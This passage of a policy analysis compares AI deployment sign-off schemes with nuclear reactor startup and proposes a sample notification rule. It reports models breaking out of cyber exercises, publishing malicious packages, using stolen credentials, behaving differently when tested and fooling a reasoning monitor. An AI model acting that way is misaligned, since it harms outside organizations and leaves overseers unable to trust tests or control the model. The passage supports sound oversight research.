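The developer could keep releasing models throughout without waiting for the verifier, which would have no power to approve or refuse a release. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. It would also have to report within seven days if new information undermined its earlier conclusions. The department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a major change to a model.

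Sending the final report to both sides at once would have prevented part of the trouble at Diablo Canyon, where PG&E commented on drafts before the NRC saw them. But the bill does not mention drafts, so a verifier could still show a draft to the developer first unless the department's rules prohibited it.

The bill has fuller rules on secrets. The verifier must have timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it needs, and must describe in its report any material limits on what it could see. A developer can impose reasonable security rules and redact the public version of the report, but state and federal law officers can ask the department to review a redaction they consider too broad. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's research this year, Anthropic decided what to remove from the public assessment. Even with the bill's rules, giving more people access to a developer's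 systems creates more chances for a leak.

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. A model that might speed up medical research could therefore carry more risk than one that wrote advertisements. The NRC, by contrast, does not lower its requirement of adequate protection for a plant whose electricity is especially valuable. Weighing benefits against risk is defensible, but security specialists would have to estimate economic and medical benefits, and the developer will usually have the most optimistic figures.

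A developer that can choose its reviewer may look for a lenient one. Anthropic's draft AI safety bill did little to prevent this. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce but certify their own qualifications, and the department could not set standards for them. Developers could pay them as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Banning payment for good results doesn't solve this problem, because an evaluator can still expect to lose the next contract after a bad result.

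The FRONTIER Act's licences are a better protection. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of safety, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report problems in writing. The bill also requires Congress's audit agency to report each year on whether the verifiers are independent.

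But people injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier might lose its business but would not have to compensate the victims. Without some protection, few organizations might accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. Requiring verifiers to carry a limited amount of insurance would be a compromise less generous to them.

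State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. In its original form, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, but would not have needed one to release a model. This defence would have given developers a financial reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier, so the attorney general would have had to choose the certifiers carefully.

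King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act's use of verifiers because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. A test that is useful today may be useless in a year, and a verifier can replace it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. However, two verifiers could use different methods and reach different answers about similar models. Under the bill, the department must set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days, which could reduce these differences.

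The system would be slow to start. The department would first need to write its rules and license a verifier with enough capacity, and the largest developers would then have up to a year to hire one. Even so, some in the industry thought the plan was too demanding. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a critic of the June draft who called its auditing regime "aggressive."

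OpenAI, by contrast, backed independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI also proposed its own federal framework, in which Congress would adopt the main features of state AI laws and then prevent the states from making their own. The FRONTIER Act would also override much of what states require of developers on catastrophic risk. A company can sincerely want audits and also welcome a single national law in place of several stricter state laws, so its support does not show that the audits would be strict enough.

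### Leaving the decision with the developer

Even under the FRONTIER Act, developers would normally decide when to expand. Each large developer would have to explain in its safety framework how it reviews test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The government would get a public report by the time a model is released. Large developers would also send the government confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They would have to register each year before developing or running a frontier model, but the department could not refuse a registration because it objected to the model.

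One reason to leave the decision with the AI company is expertise. A developer's engineers know how they trained the model, which tests it nearly failed and which safeguards keep breaking. An official would have to learn this from them. But outsiders sometimes know more. A government specialist in biological weapons may recognize a dangerous answer that an AI engineer would miss. Expertise is therefore a good reason to have the developer judge first, but a weaker reason to prevent anyone else from contradicting it.

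Fast approval matters more for AI than for reactors because AI developers make so many changes. In one month, a developer might connect a model to customers' email, let it work for eight hours without supervision and relax a filter that was blocking legitimate security research. If each change needed a permission that took ten days, as the last permission at Flamanville did, the developer could spend the whole month waiting. A badly written law could even delay repairs, because replacing a faulty safeguard is also a change to the model.

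A law could require permission only for important changes, but someone would have to define which changes are important. The FRONTIER Act has the department write criteria for a "substantial modification," such as publishing a model's weights or letting customers retrain it. Such a modification requires a new public report, but the company does not have to wait for approval. A draft statute by Ball, a writer on AI policy, includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States. A user threshold is a sensible way to find systems that affect many people, but it would miss a powerful model that only a company's own researchers used.

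Thresholds based on training can also miss dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but as training becomes more efficient, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with fewer. Commerce officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it, and Congress would have to approve any change to the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The FRONTIER Act also has spending thresholds, which its sponsors intend to spare small companies so they can concentrate on building new technology, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. These could exempt a small company that uses a very efficient method to build a dangerous model.

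Supporters of leaving the decision to developers also argue that responsibility should be clear. If a company alone decides to release a model, it can't blame an official who approved the test results. But clear responsibility protects the public only if the company expects to pay for its mistakes. A utility that ruins its reactor loses a plant worth billions of dollars. A developer whose model helps somebody make a biological weapon may still have a working product, while most of the harm falls on people who never used it. The damage could also far exceed what the company can pay.

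Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. If American developers have to wait and Chinese developers do not, a rule meant to make AI safer could help less careful companies catch up. The FRONTIER Act would apply to foreign companies that offer frontier models in the United States, which would remove part of their advantage with American customers. It could do little about a model used only in China or one whose weights anyone can download.

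How much a permission requirement would reduce an American company's lead depends on how long permission takes. A one-week wait would rarely erase that lead, even when rivals are only months behind. If permission took 35 months, as it did for fuel loading at Flamanville while EDF finished the plant, the model would be obsolete before anyone could use it.

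## Choosing who signs at each step of a model's expansion

A law could require regulator sign-off for some expansions of a frontier model and let the developer self-certify others. At Vogtle, the NRC decided whether Southern Nuclear could load fuel and left most later steps to the company. For AI, the four main steps to consider are use by the developer's own staff, access for selected outside users, general release, and wider autonomy or fewer safeguards. Reactor practice is only a partial guide, because a reactor is much easier to test than a model.

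### How AI models differ from reactors

When a company raises a reactor's power, its engineers usually have a numerical limit for each reading and a physical model that predicts it. The design stays largely the same from one plateau to the next, and operators can reduce power if a reading is too high. All of this makes it safer to let the company judge its own results.

A fixed limit leaves a company little room to favour itself. AI developers' limits need more interpretation, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the company's research threshold showed, which is a reason to have an outsider judge them. Safeguards are a partial exception, because testers can measure how long it takes to get around them. The UK government reported that its testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. They could still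 get past every system in some way. A regulator could set a minimum number of hours in advance. The developer could then certify its own result, and inspectors could repeat some of the tests.

AI tests also predict less. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 outside systems. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not predicted anything this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

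A second signature on the same audit results would not have prevented this. Poor predictions are a reason to expand in small steps, watch the model closely and keep the power to withdraw it, regardless of who signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise argues for relying less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization.

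Frequent changes to a model favour having the developer sign, because an official's approval may be out of date within days. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving limits on the model's use instead of a single version. For example, it could let a model work unsupervised for up to eight hours with a listed set of tools. The developer could then change the model within those limits if it repeated the agreed tests. A reactor's technical specifications set operating limits in a similar way.

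Who signs should depend most on whether the step can be reversed. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut off access, so a regulator can let the expansion begin and intervene later. The regulator still needs to act quickly, because withdrawing the model doesn't undo the damage it has already done. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case for requiring permission first, because nobody can recall them.

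### Models that notice tests

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In tests before release, the UK AI Security Institute found that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for test awareness in its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, in 43% of the transcripts a judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

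A model that suspects it is being tested could look safer or more dangerous than it is. It might behave better during the test. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, or they might persuade themselves that a real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

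A model's ability to tell when it is being tested makes self-certification less reliable, and sign-off too if the official relies on the same kind of test. A useful reviewer needs different evidence, such as records of the model doing real work, readings of its internal states, or tests under conditions the developer didn't try. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without the usual cyber safeguards, the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

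The number of runs also matters. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, a tester who does three has about a 49% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 20 runs, the chance falls to about 1%. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a reviewer with only a day or two would have to do many runs at once.

### The four steps

Each arrangement has something in its favour at every step:

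| Step | Self-certification | Notification condition | Sign-off | Third-party review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Research continues without delay | Officials learn that the model exists | Officials can stop a dangerous model before it helps build its successor | Reviewers can see work that leaves no public trace |
| Selected outside users | The developer knows the users and can cut them off | Officials can test the model before most people have it | Officials can check users who will get a model with fewer safeguards | Reviewers can compare test results with real use |
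| General release | Minor updates reach customers quickly | Officials can object before customers depend on the model | Officials can refuse while refusal still works, especially for published weights | The decision-maker gets evidence the developer did not produce |
| Wider autonomy or fewer safeguards | The developer can make small changes daily | Officials can see small changes adding up | Officials can protect a safeguard that an earlier approval relied on | Reviewers can test the monitors as well as the model |

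Internal use is the hardest step for outsiders to see, and a law that controlled only releases would not cover models kept for internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often give their staff versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models built to comply with any request. Developers may also connect these models to company code and let them start training runs. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended only for internal use.

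Developers have begun to run their own checks before this step. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a new 24-hour period of alignment tests before staff could use the model in agentic tools. A day of tests may catch an obvious fault but will probably miss a rare one.

A notification condition would add the most at this step, because officials can't object to a model they don't know about. Kwon and Casper note that neither California's law nor New York's defines when a developer is using a model "extensively" inside the company, or which changes require a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all.

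Third-party review also suits internal use if the reviewers work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at a reactor. AISI has simulated work that pre-release Claude models might do inside a developer, looking for signs that they would sabotage safety research. Embedded evaluators could compare such simulations with the model's real work. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a set of voluntary safety commitments from September. Amodei says the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation.

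Requiring sign-off for all internal use would delay a lot of harmless research. The case for sign-off is stronger when a model will help to build more capable ones. Anthropic's voluntary wait before such use is 14 days, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and wants development to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If so, changing who signs at each company would not be enough.

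The case for self-certification is strongest when the developer gives access to a few selected outside users, because it knows who they are, can cut off their access and can see how the model handles real work. Like a power plateau during reactor startup, this step should last long enough to produce evidence for the next decision.

Even a few users can do a lot of harm if their version has fewer safeguards, so advance notice is useful. The United States has a voluntary form of advance notice. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers would give government agencies access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft required a 90-day review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting framework a de facto licensing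 system even though it is voluntary, and notes that it is unclear which models it covers.

General release needs a stronger check, because millions of people may start using the model at once. For a hosted model similar to one already in use, a notice and a short wait should usually be enough. Regulator sign-off makes more sense for the first model to reach a new level of danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that, besides approving or refusing a release, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

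But sign-off works only if the regulator can judge the evidence. Methods for building safety cases for frontier AI are still at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), so an official could approve a long argument that nobody knows how to check. AISI has more relevant expertise than most public bodies, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

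Third-party review can supply some of the missing evidence, but a developer can skip a voluntary review. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had bypassed AISI for the first time. METR did some external testing of the model, but Anthropic chose the tester.

A compulsory reviewer can also be unavailable. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after reporting its own incident on 4 August, and could not resume most of its testing until about eight weeks later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A law that made one institute's approval compulsory would need to name a substitute.

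Giving a model more autonomy or weakening its safeguards can be more dangerous than releasing a new model. Anthropic concluded that the cyber safeguards on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Removing such a safeguard should therefore need the regulator's sign-off, at least if an earlier approval relied on it. The developer could certify smaller changes itself within an approved range and notify the regulator before going beyond it.

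Reviewers should test the developer's monitors at this step too. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### When sign-off is worth the wait

A simple calculation helps to show when sign-off is worth its cost. It pays if

u × d × H > t × c + (1 − u) × f × F

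The left side is the average harm the reviewer prevents. u is the chance that a model is unsafe even though its developer passed it, d is the share of those unsafe models the reviewer catches, and H is the harm one of them would cause. The right side is the cost of delay plus the cost of wrongly refusing safe models. The review takes t days at a cost of c per day, f is the share of safe models the reviewer wrongly refuses, and F is the cost of each refusal.

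In this invented example, u is 1%, H is $10 billion, t is 14 days, c is $2 million, f is 5% and F is $200 million. Without a reviewer, the expected harm is $100 million per model. With one, the delay costs $28 million and wrongful refusals cost $9.9 million on average, for a total of $37.9 million. To break even, the reviewer therefore has to catch about 38% of the unsafe models that the developer passed.

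The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Share the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| No change | 38% |
| Review takes 3 days | 16% |
| Review takes 30 days | 70% |
| Review takes 60 days | Sign-off cannot pay |
| Reviewer wrongly refuses 20% of safe models | 68% |
| Chance of an unsafe model is 0.1% | Sign-off cannot pay |
| Chance of an unsafe model is 5% | 7.5% |
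| Harm is $1 billion | Sign-off cannot pay |
| Harm is $100 billion | 4% |

In the original example, each extra day of review costs $2 million, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the reviewer's catch rate by at least two percentage points. The first days of review may easily do this, but later days may not. A wait of 60 to 90 days makes sense only if the expected harm is larger than in the example or the delay costs less. Some people who worry about advanced AI think the harm could be far greater than $10 billion, and this disagreement matters more than any detail of the review.

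A reviewer's presence could also make the developer less careful. Suppose the chance that the developer passes an unsafe model rises from 1% to 1.5% because its staff expect someone else to catch mistakes. The reviewer would then have to catch about 59% of unsafe models for sign-off to be worthwhile.

A developer doing the same calculation will usually reach a different answer, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose it expects to pay for 5% of the $10 billion. Its expected loss per model from unsafe releases is then $5 million, so it would not want to spend $37.9 million on even a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer catches 60% of unsafe models, society gains about $22 million per model but the developer loses about $35 million, so a sensible manager could refuse a review that the public ought to want.

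The developer may also overstate how much is lost by waiting. If its customers use a rival's model for two weeks, much of its lost revenue goes to the rival and isn't a loss to society. Officials can be biased toward refusing, because the public may blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice the benefits of a safe model they wrongly refused.

### A sample notification condition

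A notice with a waiting period is a compromise. The regulator has to act to stop a model, so it will probably hold back fewer safe ones. If the wrongful refusal rate in the example falls from 5% to 1%, the regulator needs to catch only 30% of unsafe models instead of 38%. But it will let some unsafe models through by failing to act in time.

The following condition is an illustration for hosted models. The contents of the notice partly follow *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which recommends disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

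1. The developer must notify the regulator before it first gives a frontier model to staff for ordinary work or AI research, to selected outside users, or to the public. It must also give notice before it extends the model's autonomy or access beyond what an earlier notice covered, or weakens a safeguard that an earlier notice relied on.
2. The notice must describe what the model can do, who will use it, what it can reach and which safeguards apply. It must name the person who approved the expansion.
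3. The notice must list every result that missed a limit set before testing, every unfinished test and every unresolved objection from staff or outside reviewers. For each one, the developer must explain why it is safe to proceed.
4. The developer must state when it last tested its ability to cut off access, and how long that took.
5. The developer must wait 10 working days after the regulator confirms that the notice is complete. If the regulator does not confirm this or identify what is missing within two working days, the wait begins then.
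6. The regulator may object in writing during the wait. An objection stops the expansion for up to 30 days while the regulator decides whether to issue an order. The developer may appeal to a court against an order.
7. If the regulator does not object, the developer may proceed when the wait ends. The regulator may still order it to stop later.
8. The developer may make an urgent repair that strengthens a safeguard without waiting, but must report it within 24 hours.
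9. This condition does not permit the developer to publish a model's weights. For that, it needs the regulator's written permission.

The third clause requires the reasoning that Southern Nuclear's one-sentence letters at Vogtle left out. The fifth starts the waiting period when the regulator confirms receipt, as at Vermont Yankee, but prevents an overworked regulator from delaying a model by failing to confirm. Ten working days equal the 14 calendar days in the cost example. A developer could reduce that cost by sending the notice for general release while selected users are still trying the model.

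The condition needs a regulator that can read a technical notice and respond within two weeks. Without enough qualified staff, the regulator would let most notices through unread, and the wait would cost money without making anyone safer. The time limits are guesses, so a legislature could start with them and require the regulator to publish how often it needed longer.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

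A count of refusals reveals little, as with the hold points in Finland, France and Canada. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Someone judging a scheme should also look for these warning signs:

- **Nobody can name the person who decided.** Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable decision owner and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If a company can offer only a committee's name and a written procedure, its control may exist mainly on paper.
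- **Checking takes up less and less of the schedule.** The same paper proposes publishing the time spent building each system alongside the time spent checking it. If models arrive twice as often and reviewers have no more staff, they must do less for each one.
- **The notices all look alike.** Different models should have different weaknesses. Nearly identical notices suggest that someone is filling in a template.
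- **Unfinished work keeps moving to a later step.** To catch what happened at Darlington, an official should ask how many items from the previous notice are still open.
- **Limits rise whenever a model reaches them.** As at Vermont Yankee, somebody outside the company should check the reason before the expansion goes ahead.
- **The most capable models stay out of the scheme.** A developer might keep them for internal use when the law covers only releases, or train them just below a computing threshold.
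- **The public can't read the rules.** The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials may need to keep some test questions secret, but outsiders should be able to find out which models the rules cover and who makes the decision.
- **Serious faults come to light mainly through incidents.** Anthropic changed its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Correcting the rating was the right response, but it also meant that the earlier assessments had been too confident.
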